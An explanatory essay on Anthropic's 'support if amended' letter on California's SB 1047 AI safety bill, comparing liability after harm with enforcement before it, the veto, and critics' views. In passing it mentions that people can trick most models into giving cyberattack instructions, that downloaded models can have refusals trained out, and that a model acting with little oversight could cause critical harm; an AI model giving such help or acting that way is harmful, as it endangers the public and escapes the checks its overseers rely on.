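# Anthropic's "support if amended" letter on California SB 1047: liability after harm or enforcement before it

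## The bill, the letter and the veto

SB 1047 was a California bill meant to prevent catastrophes involving the largest artificial intelligence models. Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it on 7 February 2024. It would have required companies that train such models to write down how they would test and control them, and would have let the state sue a company for doing this badly. Both houses of the legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

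On 23 July, while the bill was still in committee, Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, told the legislature that it would support the bill only if it was rewritten. Anthropic agreed that developers should have safety plans, but it did not want the state to judge those plans, or punish a company over them, before anything had gone wrong. It wanted the law to penalize a company when a catastrophe happened and a bad plan had contributed to it.

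### The bill in July 2024

Lawmakers had already amended SB 1047 eight times when Anthropic wrote, and the versions differ a good deal. In April, the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) analyzed a version that centered on whether a developer could "reasonably exclude" dangerous capabilities in a model before training it. Anthropic was responding to the 3 July version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which no longer contained that test.

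The July bill applied to "covered models". Until 2027, these were models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power at average cloud prices. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further) also counted if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated in June that the most advanced models at the time had used roughly a tenth of 10^26 operations, so lawmakers were writing rules for models that did not yet exist. From 2027, a new state office could change the operations threshold but not the $100 million threshold, which only the legislature could lower.

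The bill sought to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model had given precise instructions. The same level of harm counted if a model caused it while acting with little human oversight, and if its actions would be a serious enough crime had a person committed them. A catch-all clause added other harms of comparable severity. Harm did not count if the model had merely supplied information that was publicly accessible elsewhere. But a model could "enable" a critical harm as well as cause one, so a developer had to consider what a terrorist might do with its product.

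Before training a covered model, the developer had to put in place a safety and security protocol (SSP), a written plan for testing the model and managing its catastrophic risks. Following the plan had to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill said only that reasonable assurance did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". The SSP had to describe the tests, and the results that would count as sufficient, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the procedure. It also had to state when the developer would shut the model down completely. The developer chose the tests, but the state could argue in court that they were inadequate.

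Besides requiring the plan, the bill barred developers from releasing a covered model that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They had to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury, report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2028, hire an outside auditor annually. The bill also protected whistleblowers, made operators of large computing clusters check who their customers were, required public price lists for access to models and clusters, and provided for a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

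Developers would have sent their paperwork to the Frontier Model Division (FMD), a new office inside the existing Government Operations Agency (GovOps), under a five-member Board of Frontier Models. The FMD would have reviewed the certifications, advised the Attorney General on possible violations and issued guidance. Developers only had to "consider" that guidance, but the bill also told the FMD to issue standards, including more specific requirements under the developers' duties. A company could reasonably wonder whether it could safely consider a standard and then reject it. Developers would not have needed permission from the FMD or anyone else to train or release a model, and the Assembly committee stressed that the bill set up no licensing regime.

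### Negligence, penalties and court orders

Much of the law on accidents applies after the harm has happened. As the Senate Judiciary Committee summarizes it, California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause by "want of ordinary care or skill", which is called negligence. Someone who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation, and thereby caused actual damage. Carelessness alone is not enough. Any money the court awards goes to the person harmed. The prospect of having to pay is supposed to make people careful beforehand, and in its letter, Anthropic calls an approach built on that effect "deterrence".

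A civil penalty is money owed to the state for breaking a rule. It doesn't require a criminal conviction or proof that anyone was hurt. An injunction, or injunctive relief, is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and a court can issue one when harm is threatened but hasn't yet happened. A health department can penalize a restaurant for a filthy kitchen even if no customer has fallen ill, whereas a customer can sue for food poisoning only after getting it.

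The July bill also contained both liability after harm and enforcement before it. Breaking any of the developer's duties was unlawful even if no harm had occurred. For violations from 2026 onward, the Attorney General could seek a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, that comes to about $10 million and then $30 million. A court could order a developer to modify a model, shut it down or delete it, but only if the model had already caused death, injury or harm to property, had been involved in theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. In practice, enforcement before harm would have meant fines for inadequate plans and missed duties, with court orders reserved for emergencies.

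It is hard to say how much that power would have achieved. *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, describes it as the bill's main means of preventing catastrophes in advance, because the Attorney General could sue over a grossly inadequate testing plan. But the commentary calls it "extremely unclear" how likely this was to happen, and suggests that much would probably depend on who ran the FMD.

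The bill also kept liability after harm. It left existing negligence law standing and allowed the Attorney General to seek damages on top of penalties. The Frontier Model Division would have drafted model jury instructions on how to judge whether a developer's safety and security protocol was better or worse than those of similar companies. Developers would face some liability after a catastrophe with or without SB 1047. The dispute was over whether the state should also be able to act earlier, and on what grounds. The Assembly committee thought it should, and quoted the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which said that waiting for concrete harms "will almost certainly result in regulation being too late".

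### The letter

Hank Dempsey, Anthropic's state and local policy lead, signed the seven-page letter (Anthropic (2024)) and addressed it to Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, an Oakland Democrat who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Wiener received only a copy, though people often describe it as a letter to him.

Dempsey addressed the letter to Wicks because Wicks's committee, which the letter refers to as "the final committee", was the last place to ask for large changes to the bill. The Senate had passed the bill 32–1 in May. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024), it still had to get through Wicks's committee on 15 August and win final approval by the end of that month.

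Axios' *Anthropic weighs in on California AI bill* (2024) first reported the letter on 25 July. Axios quoted from the letter without publishing it, and the copy that then circulated came from the San Francisco Chronicle. Commenters under the LessWrong post asked what evidence there was that Anthropic had written it. The Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) reported its date, author and addressee on 16 August. In a second letter on 21 August, addressed to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) confirmed that it had submitted a "Support if Amended" letter several weeks before.

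"Support if amended" is a standard label for a position on a bill, but it can suggest more support than Anthropic offered. Dempsey wrote that Anthropic did not support SB 1047 in its current form. The company committed to supporting the bill only "if all of our proposed amendments are made". If the committee accepted only some of them, Anthropic "may or may not" support the result. Anthropic asked for six main changes, including abolishing the FMD and sharply cutting pre-harm enforcement, and nine more that it called minor.

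### The votes and the veto

Anthropic did not get every change it had asked for. On 15 August Wiener announced amendments that, among other things, dropped the Frontier Model Division and the perjury penalty. KQED reported that they also took away the Attorney General's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. Wiener said the changes took Anthropic's concerns into account. In its letter of 21 August, Anthropic told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this.

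The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate agreed to the changes the next day by 30 to 9. Slightly different figures also circulate because Senator Scott Wiener's office announced the results immediately, giving the Assembly vote as 49–15 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and the Senate vote as 29–9 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. The governor faced pressure from both sides. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and eight other California Democrats in Congress. Elon Musk and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it.

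In his veto message to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) first objected to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He thought the central question was whether to regulate a model based on its cost and the number of computations used to develop it, or on its actual risks. He wrote that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. The Assembly committee had recognized part of this problem in June. It wanted the FMD to be able to adjust the number of operations in the threshold, because it accepted that a model below the threshold might one day be capable of critical harm and that models above it might prove harmless. But adjusting that number could not have brought a dangerous model that was cheap to train under the bill.

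Newsom also complained that the bill ignored whether people used a system in a high-risk environment, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He said it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" as long as a large system performed them. He was right that the bill's duties depended on the model and not on its use, but he gave less weight to their purpose. Developers had to guard against mass casualties and damage on the scale of $500 million, and a model that mostly answers customer-service questions can still help someone build a weapon.

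Newsom's remaining objection was that the bill lacked an empirical basis. He wanted rules informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and pointed to work under way at the federal AI Safety Institute and in his own administration. He did not say which findings would have justified a bill like this one, or which of its provisions the existing evidence contradicted.

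Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". He called for safety protocols, "proactive guardrails" and severe, enforceable consequences for bad actors, and he accepted that California might have to act without Congress.

Newsom's message did not discuss the choice between liability after harm and enforcement before it. His remark about not waiting is consistent with the view that the state should act early, while his remark that strategies against catastrophic risk were "rapidly evolving" resembles one of Anthropic's reasons for not fixing standards yet. Before the bill reached him, the August amendments had already narrowed the power in the July version that Anthropic objected to most. His main complaint would also have applied to Anthropic's own version, which kept the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million and only let GovOps raise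 them.

The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, a step the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* described as unusual, but it did not. Wiener called the veto a "missed opportunity". Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* reported that Newsom announced on the day of the veto that he was working on guardrails with Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047, and other experts. He later convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models to draw up a policy framework for regulating such models (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

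## Anthropic's case for liability after harm and safety plans written by developers

In its July letter, Anthropic agreed with much of what the bill's supporters believed about the danger. Most AI systems could not yet cause a catastrophe, Dempsey wrote, but there was "a strong likelihood" that they would be able to in the near future, and private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage the risk. Anthropic therefore wanted some kind of law, but it thought much of SB 1047 did little to prevent catastrophes. It proposed cutting the bill down to a "safety core" that would require large developers to have an SSP and tell the public honestly how it works, and would give them a reason to make it effective.

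Several companies already had such safety plans. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published their own policies, and 16 companies promised to publish safety plans at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Anthropic had applied its policy to two major product launches and found the burden reasonable, so it had little reason to oppose a law requiring developers to have a plan.

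### What the state could and could not enforce

Under Anthropic's proposal, any company developing a model that cost more than $100 million to train would have to write and publish an SSP, with redactions where appropriate. The state would not prescribe the contents or penalize a company for a weak plan. The proposal was stricter than the July bill in one respect, because the bill required developers to send the SSP to the FMD but not to publish it.

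Dempsey summarized the enforcement that would remain before any harm as a matter of "honesty and transparency", with the state making sure that companies published their plans and did not misrepresent how well they followed them. The detailed amendments went somewhat further, letting the state act if a company failed to develop, publish or implement an SSP, if it made materially false statements about one, or if there was an imminent, catastrophic risk to public safety. Because they covered failure to "implement" a plan, a developer that promised a test and then skipped it would have broken the law even if it never lied about it.

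Anthropic was thus asking to narrow pre-harm enforcement. The Center for AI Safety, whose Action Fund was one of the bill's sponsors, overstated this request in its *AI Safety Newsletter #40*. The newsletter described it as removing civil penalties for violations unless they resulted in harm or an imminent risk to public safety, and left out the penalties Anthropic would have kept for lying about a safety plan or not following it.

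The quality of the plan would start to matter once a catastrophe had happened. If the SSP fell short of best practices or relevant standards, and the shortfall "materially contributed" to the catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if a terrorist or other user had misused the model. Dempsey called this the core of the proposal. The amendment meant to carry it out was milder, making the quality of the SSP "a factor" in deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. A developer with a poor plan would be more likely to lose in court, but not certain to.

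### Why Anthropic did not want the state to set standards

Anthropic's main reason was that nobody yet knew what a good safety plan looked like. Dempsey accepted that enforcement before harm might make sense in a mature industry with known best practices, but wrote that in AI safety those practices were still "the subject of original scientific research". Anthropic said that its leaders, including chief executive Dario Amodei, had spent months drafting its Responsible Scaling Policy, and that the first product launch under it still uncovered many ambiguities.

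Anthropic had said this before it wrote to the legislature. In *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), published that May, it admitted that the policy was ambiguous in places and warned that overly specific requirements were unlikely to last while the research questions remained open. Experts disagreed about which risks to prioritize, even in established fields such as biological and nuclear weapons. Testers also could not guarantee that they had found everything a model could do, because better techniques might later draw out more.

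Later events support the claim that these plans were immature. In October 2024, Anthropic (2023) reported on the policy's public page that it had not fully met the policy's requirements in a few cases. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step. The company judged the resulting risk minimal. It then replaced the three-month testing interval with a six-month one, rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and revised it three more times by the end of May.

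This is good evidence that safety plans need to change often, but weaker evidence that the state should not enforce their quality. Under the July bill, developers would have had to review their SSPs every year, and they could have changed them if they sent the FMD the new version within ten business days. The bill would not have frozen anyone's plan, although binding FMD standards might have done so in practice. The argument also doesn't make clear when state enforcement would become appropriate. In the May post, Anthropic hoped to move from voluntary commitments to best practices and then to "well-crafted regulations", yet two years later it was still rewriting its own policy. Its July proposal would still have left it some legal risk for such lapses, since finishing a promised test late is arguably a failure to implement the plan.

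Anthropic also distrusted the proposed agency, the FMD. Dempsey wrote that there was a substantial risk that the state would "simply be wrong" about what prevents catastrophes, and would make companies spend effort on rules that did not help. The FMD would have a broad and vague mandate and no firsthand experience of building frontier models. Depending on its opinions or politics, it might harm startups and independent developers as well as the large companies the bill was aimed at. The bill's drafters had tried to address part of this concern. The California Legislature's July text reserved one seat each for the AI industry, the open-source community and academia on the board above the FMD. That would have brought in some expertise, but it would not have settled how far the FMD could go in adding requirements.

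Anthropic thought developers were better placed than the agency to choose safety measures, because they know their systems best and can change course faster than a regulator. In a *Yale Journal on Regulation* article on tort law and frontier AI, Ramakrishnan agrees that society relies heavily on developers to discover and reduce AI risks, and thinks this is largely unavoidable. But Ramakrishnan also expects the threat of liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing those risks, which would waste the knowledge Anthropic wanted to use.

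Anthropic also hoped that a shorter bill would win more support, because it blamed much of the opposition to SB 1047 on provisions outside the safety core. Dempsey thought the scheme should appeal even to "honest skeptics of catastrophic risk". A company that thought AI-assisted bioterrorism was a fantasy could publish a plan that did little about it, and would face no penalty unless it turned out to be wrong. Dempsey added that such companies would be acting "at their own peril". That is true of their legal liability, but their mistake could also harm other people.

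### The laptop comparison

A company might reasonably object to paying for a crime that someone else committed with its product. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the California Chamber of Commerce making this objection. The Chamber thought liability should rest with the user who intended the harm, because a developer could not foresee or block every possible misuse.

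Anthropic took the other side, comparing AI models with laptops. If a terrorist used a laptop to plan and carry out a mass attack, courts would not hold the manufacturer responsible, and Dempsey thought they would be right. The manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent that use, since a laptop cannot distinguish an attack plan from a school essay. An AI model is different because it is intelligent, and developers "can in principle" train it to refuse to take part in destructive acts and to resist people who try to misuse it. Anthropic concluded that because developers have some power to prevent the harm, they have a duty to investigate potentially catastrophic uses of their models and take reasonable measures against them.

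This was a substantial concession from a company that would be a defendant, but it depends on the words "in principle". The comparison is most persuasive when the developer runs the model on its own computers and can watch for misuse, and less persuasive when anyone can download the model and train the refusals out of it. Anthropic addressed part of this problem in a separate amendment. Under it, a company that further trained someone else's model would become responsible for a new model if it spent at least $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. For a model that cost $500 million, the threshold would be $50 million. A terrorist group with a small budget would never reach it, so the original developer could still face a claim.

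### Negligence, with the plan as evidence

Anthropic was proposing a form of negligence liability, in which a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability is harsher. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Weil gives the example of a neighbor's pet tiger that bites off someone's hand. The owner has to pay even if they took reasonable precautions, because the law treats some activities as abnormally dangerous. Weil draws a parallel between these activities and developing frontier AI. Under Anthropic's scheme, a developer that had carefully followed an excellent SSP would have a strong defense, even if many people had died.

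Dempsey described the rewritten bill as "mostly a way of strengthening and clarifying existing tort law" (the law of civil wrongs, including negligence). That is a fair description. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, AI developers already owe a duty of reasonable care to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk. As another Lawfare article notes, courts can allow negligence claims against developers without a new statute.

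The amendments would have added some certainty. A court trying a case about a new technology has to decide what a careful company would have done, and it could have used the published SSPs as evidence. Dempsey called them "public artifacts" that record what each company believes reasonable care to be. A plaintiff could have compared the defendant's plan with those of its competitors and held the defendant to its own promises. As companies learned more and improved their plans, the standard would have risen without new legislation.

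### One invented case under both schemes

Suppose that in 2026 a developer spends $200 million on computing power to train a model. The section of its SSP on biological weapons says only that staff will ask the model twenty textbook questions about pathogens before release. The developer publishes the plan, asks the questions and reports the answers truthfully. It then releases the model, and nothing goes wrong for a year.

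Under the July bill, the Attorney General could sue at once. The state would have to prove only that the plan did not meet the bill's requirements, for example that twenty questions could not give "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The court could impose a civil penalty of up to $20 million, or $60 million for a repeat violation, but could order the developer to shut the model down only if the danger was imminent.

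Under Anthropic's proposal, the Attorney General would have no case, because the developer has published a plan, followed it and told the truth about it. The state could act if staff had skipped the questions or lied about the answers, or if it learned of an imminent catastrophic risk. Otherwise, biologists could publicly criticize the plan, but the developer would not have to change it.

Now suppose a terrorist group uses the model to help make a biological weapon, and an attack with the weapon causes mass casualties and $600 million of damage. The mass casualties make this a critical harm under the July bill.

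The Attorney General could still seek the July bill's penalty, and would still have to prove only that the plan was inadequate, not that its faults had led to the attack. The state could also seek damages, including punitive damages, and ask the court to order the model modified, shut down or deleted, though the developer might argue that the terrorists, not its model, had "caused" the deaths. Victims could bring their own negligence claims.

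Under Anthropic's plan, a plaintiff would have to prove more. They would first have to show that the SSP fell short of best practice. They might point to competitors that ran trials comparing what people could do with a model and with an ordinary search engine, a method Anthropic had described in May as valuable but slow. They would then have to show that this shortcoming materially contributed to the attack, perhaps because a proper trial would have revealed the model's abilities and led the developer to block the answers the terrorists used. The developer could reply that other companies' plans were no more thorough, or that the terrorists would have succeeded anyway. If it lost, it would share liability with the terrorists, who probably could not pay $600 million.

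Anthropic did not specify who would sue or how a court should divide liability. Victims could sue under ordinary negligence law, but the letter left open whether the Attorney General could also recover damages. *Re*, the LessWrong commentary on the letter, found it unclear who would judge the quality of an SSP, and noted that courts would almost certainly lack experts in the field.

The developer would face a possible $600 million claim under both schemes, but the July bill added the risk of an earlier penalty. If the developer sees a 1 percent chance of owing the full $600 million, its expected cost is $6 million. An even chance of a $20 million penalty for the thin plan would add $10 million, more than doubling the financial reason to write a better one. If the developer instead sees a 5 percent chance of catastrophe and full liability, the expected cost is $30 million, and the penalty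 matters less. Anthropic's scheme therefore puts very little pressure on the skeptics it was supposed to win over, because the pressure is greatest on companies that already take catastrophic risk seriously.

### The other requests

Most of the remaining amendments would have removed or softened duties that Anthropic thought did little to prevent catastrophes. Anthropic wanted to abolish the FMD because it would have no standards to enforce. It wanted to drop the public price lists for models and computing clusters because it thought they had nothing to do with safety and might distort the market. It also wanted to delete the rule that cloud providers check who their largest customers are, because it thought federal requirements already covered this. *Re* expresses sympathy for the pricing change but less certainty about deleting the customer checks, since the federal rules might depend on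 an executive order that the next president could repeal.

Anthropic wanted less exacting requirements for reproducible tests, because a training run can last months and a developer cannot fully describe every later test before training begins. It also wanted the bill to drop the perjury language and the catch-all category of critical harm, and to exempt military and intelligence operations in line with US national security objectives. It proposed replacing orders to delete a model with "full securing", which meant destroying all but a few copies and keeping those under high security. The company pointed out that deletion could destroy an asset that had taken enormous time and resources to create.

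Anthropic proposed substantive changes to the bill's whistleblower protections. The July bill protected employees who told the state that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law. Anthropic wanted the bill to cover only reports about false statements or failures to follow the SSP, and to exclude contractors, a group it thought might include anyone "from data labelers to food vendors". It worried that employees would leak trade secrets over matters unrelated to catastrophic risk, and it said existing Labor Code protections would remain. With Anthropic's changes, though, the bill would not have protected an employee in the invented case who reported that the twenty questions were dangerously inadequate, because the developer was following its plan and telling the truth.

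Anthropic also asked for 15 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident, because a short deadline would distract the people dealing with it. That concern is sensible when a company is still working out whether anything serious has happened. But the bill counted the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, as an incident. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and with a 15-day deadline the state might not have learned of the theft for two weeks.

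## Why critics found liability after harm too weak or too broad

Some critics thought the threat of a lawsuit would do too little to prevent a catastrophe, because no company could pay for the worst damage and a lawsuit would come too late to undo it. Others, mostly opponents of SB 1047 in any form, thought even liability after harm would discourage companies from releasing useful models.

### Damage no company could pay for

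A company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it. That reason weakens when the harm would exceed everything the company owns. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Anthropic's letter gave the example of a developer with $5 billion. If its model caused $1 billion of damage, the developer could pay and liability would work as intended, but if the model contributed to a $400 billion catastrophe, the developer would lose its $5 billion and the victims would never recover the rest.

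Suppose a precaution costs $50 million and cuts the chance of the $400 billion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On average it saves society $400 million, so it is well worth buying. But the developer can't lose more than $5 billion, so the precaution saves it only $5 million, and a developer that thinks only about money will skip it. For the $1 billion harm, the same reduction in risk is worth $1 million to both society and the developer, so both would benefit from a precaution that costs $500,000 but not from one that costs $50 million. In general, if a precaution lowers the probability of a harm H by Δp, society gains Δp × H, while a developer with assets A gains only Δp × min(A, H).

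This calculation assumes that the developer pays whenever its model contributes to a catastrophe. Anthropic proposed a form of negligence liability. As the legal economist Shavell (2008) explains in *Liability for Accidents*, a company that meets the court's standard of care under a negligence rule escapes liability altogether, which can make a precaution more attractive. If the overall risk of catastrophe were 2 percent, escaping the whole claim would be worth about $100 million to the developer, twice what the precaution costs. However, Anthropic also wanted plaintiffs to show that the faults in a plan had materially contributed to the catastrophe. If courts read this as limiting liability to catastrophes the precaution would have prevented, the developer's saving would fall back to $5 million.

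The threat of bankruptcy is probably frightening enough for many executives, but a company can only go bankrupt once. If a $5 billion harm would already bankrupt it, the threat gives it no extra reason to guard against a $400 billion one.

Weil, the law professor who compared frontier AI to a pet tiger, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI would come from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate, but he still wants to rely on liability. In a summary of the article, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he proposes strict liability together with two remedies for harms of this size.

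One remedy is compulsory insurance, with more coverage required for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer would have to persuade an insurer to sell it a policy before training or releasing a model, which would help if the developer's leaders underrated the danger. Another LessWrong commenter liked the idea, provided that premiums accurately reflected safety practices and that some catastrophes were small enough for the insurer to survive. Weil accepts that no plausible policy could cover the worst cases. Compulsory insurance would also be a kind of control before harm, because a developer could not go ahead without a policy, but insurers would make that decision instead of the state.

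Weil's other remedy is to charge companies for the catastrophe in advance, by adding punitive damages when a smaller, related accident happens. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of causing a $100 million accident and a 0.1 percent chance of causing the $400 billion catastrophe, and the same precautions would reduce both risks. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $400 million. To charge the developer for it through the smaller accident, a court would have to add $4 billion to the damages, which a $5 billion developer could just about pay. If the smaller accident had only a 1 percent chance, the court would have to add $40 billion, which the developer could not pay.

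The proposal therefore depends on warning shots, accidents serious enough to sue over but small enough that the company can pay the damages. Weil concedes that it would work poorly if companies expected few such accidents. Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the larger risk, so he wants damages to depend on how closely an accident is connected to that risk. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct and have never based them on harm that did not occur, so Weil thinks legislation is the likelier route. He was still arguing for both remedies, neither of which Anthropic's letter had requested, in a February 2026 talk advertised in Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

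### Who should judge a safety plan, and when

Even when a company can pay, somebody has to decide whether its safety plan was good enough. The LessWrong commentator who went through Anthropic's requests was not convinced that a court would do this better than the Frontier Model Division, although courts seemed harder to capture. But a court would have the advantage of examining one company's plan after seeing how it had failed. Shavell, in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, also argues that because negligence cases arise only after harm, courts can examine a defendant's conduct more closely than regulators usually do.

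Other critics worried about timing. One LessWrong commenter argued that if powerful AI was two or three years away, California had to start building its institutions at once, because they would take two or three years to set up. Anthropic's own forecast supports this concern. It wrote in its August letter to Newsom that serious misuse might be possible in as little as one to three years. The usual reply is that a new agency might be bad at its job, as Anthropic had said of the FMD. That is a good reason to limit an agency's early powers, but the state could still hire experts and have them study companies' plans and incident reports.

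In his newsletter *AI #78*, Zvi Mowshowitz warned that a company might knowingly "roll the dice". It might get lucky, and if it didn't, it might already have collapsed or be able to delay the case for years. Later that month he wrote that deterrence was "not a viable strategy on its own", and that if powerful AI was near, he was baffled to see Anthropic "terrified of absolutely any form of pre-harm enforcement".

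The claim about Anthropic's fear goes too far. Anthropic would have let the state act before any harm occurred if a company failed to publish its plan, didn't follow it, or lied about it, or if a catastrophe was imminent. Mowshowitz himself had described Anthropic as asking to "greatly narrow" such enforcement. But his main objection still applies to a company that openly publishes a bad plan and follows it, like the invented developer with its twenty textbook questions.

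The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a similar complaint in *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, writing that the state could now use the amended bill "basically only" after something really bad had happened. He also expected very rich companies to have little trouble with the "reasonable care" standard in court. He supported the bill anyway, hoping it would make at least one company think harder about what it was doing.

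### When a company rewrites its own plan

Anthropic's own safety policy later gave these critics more evidence. Earlier versions committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026.

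Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a collective action problem as the reason. If one developer paused while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. In a post accompanying the new policy, Anthropic added that it often could not tell whether a model had passed a danger threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that a single company might find some of the strictest safeguards impossible.

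The new policy still commits Anthropic to delaying highly capable models in two situations. One is when it has a clear lead over its competitors and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The other is when there is strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make that argument and Anthropic has not matched their safety measures. In April, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, but did not commit to doing so. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments.

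Under the law Anthropic proposed in 2024, it could have made this change as long as it published the new plan and followed it. Under the July bill, the Attorney General could have asked a court whether the new plan still gave reasonable assurance against catastrophe. Liability would have given Anthropic some reason to keep the old promise, since a plaintiff could show a jury both versions. But Anthropic could have answered that its competitors had made no such promise. A court can still find a company careless when its whole industry does the same thing, but it is harder to persuade.

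Anthropic's explanation is also a good argument for rules that bind every developer, and the company now seems to agree. Its 2026 policy concludes that the best approach is probably for third parties to govern all frontier developers and decide which of their safety arguments are adequate. In 2024, Anthropic did not want the state to make that judgment before a catastrophe. It has moved considerably closer to the critics' position, though the policy mentions national regulation as one possibility and so does not amount to support for a California agency.

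### Shavell's four conditions

Economists were comparing liability with regulation long before anyone proposed either for AI. Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983, published in a law journal in 1984) bases the choice on who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

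Developers know their models better than officials do, which is a reason to favor liability. But this advantage is smaller than Anthropic suggested in 2024. Anthropic reported that by February 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Those tests could not show that the risk was high either, and a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. Governments also know things that companies don't, particularly about weapons.

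The largest catastrophes could cause more damage than a developer can pay for, which favors regulation over liability. This matters less near the bottom of the range SB 1047 covered, since a large developer could pay for $500 million of damage.

The chance of escaping a lawsuit favors regulation in some cases but not others. Weil expects that victims could trace many AI harms to a particular system, which is much easier than tracing the effects of greenhouse gases to one polluter. Tracing would be harder if terrorists had used several models or modified a downloaded copy. Nobody could sue after human extinction, so this condition clearly favors regulation for the worst outcomes.

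Liability costs less to administer than regulation because courts do no work until somebody suffers harm, whereas regulators have to check companies all the time. But lawsuits are expensive once they start. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more for every dollar it delivers to victims. SB 1047 would have covered only a handful of companies, so inspecting them would have cost very little compared with a catastrophe.

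Shavell concluded that society should directly constrain activities that pose major hazards to health or the environment, which supports the critics who wanted enforcement before harm. But Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that combining liability with regulation is generally better than using either alone, because regulators know too little about the risk and companies may escape paying for the harm they cause. The July bill combined them in roughly this way, although the model can't show whether the Frontier Model Division would have set sensible standards.

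Legal scholars disagree about how to balance tort liability and regulation for AI. Weil (2024) wrote *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* in response to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until meaningful regulation arrives.

### The case against even this much liability

Opponents of the bill objected first to its effect on open models, which anyone can download and modify. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that the bill would hold a model's original developer liable when somebody else misused it (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She predicted that developers would respond by withholding open models. Smaller companies that could not afford to train their own would then lose access to them.

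Lofgren did not think the August amendments solved the problem. In a letter to the speaker of the Assembly, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote that people could still release such models in other states and Californians could download them. They preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make weapons.

Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* defends the bill, arguing that it largely clarified the duty of reasonable care developers already had. Mowshowitz pointed out that a developer would be liable only if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused or materially enabled a catastrophe. He asked whether the developers who objected had been planning to be careless.

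This answers the claim that developers would be liable for every misuse, but it doesn't fully answer Lofgren. The developer of an open model can't monitor its users or withdraw the model after a mistake. If the model is dangerous enough, reasonable care may mean not releasing it, and Mowshowitz acknowledged that releasing an open model could be negligent. Lofgren saw a threat to open development, while the bill's supporters thought a model that could help kill thousands of people shouldn't be put on the internet. They disagreed mostly about how likely such a model was.

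Dean Ball objected that the bill was vague. In *SB 1047 is Amended*, he argued that people could already trick nearly all models into giving instructions for a cyberattack, depending on how precise the instructions had to be, which courts would decide unpredictably. He feared that developers would in effect face strict liability, especially if they released open models. He also complained that the bill did not say what should happen when a safety measure made a model less useful.

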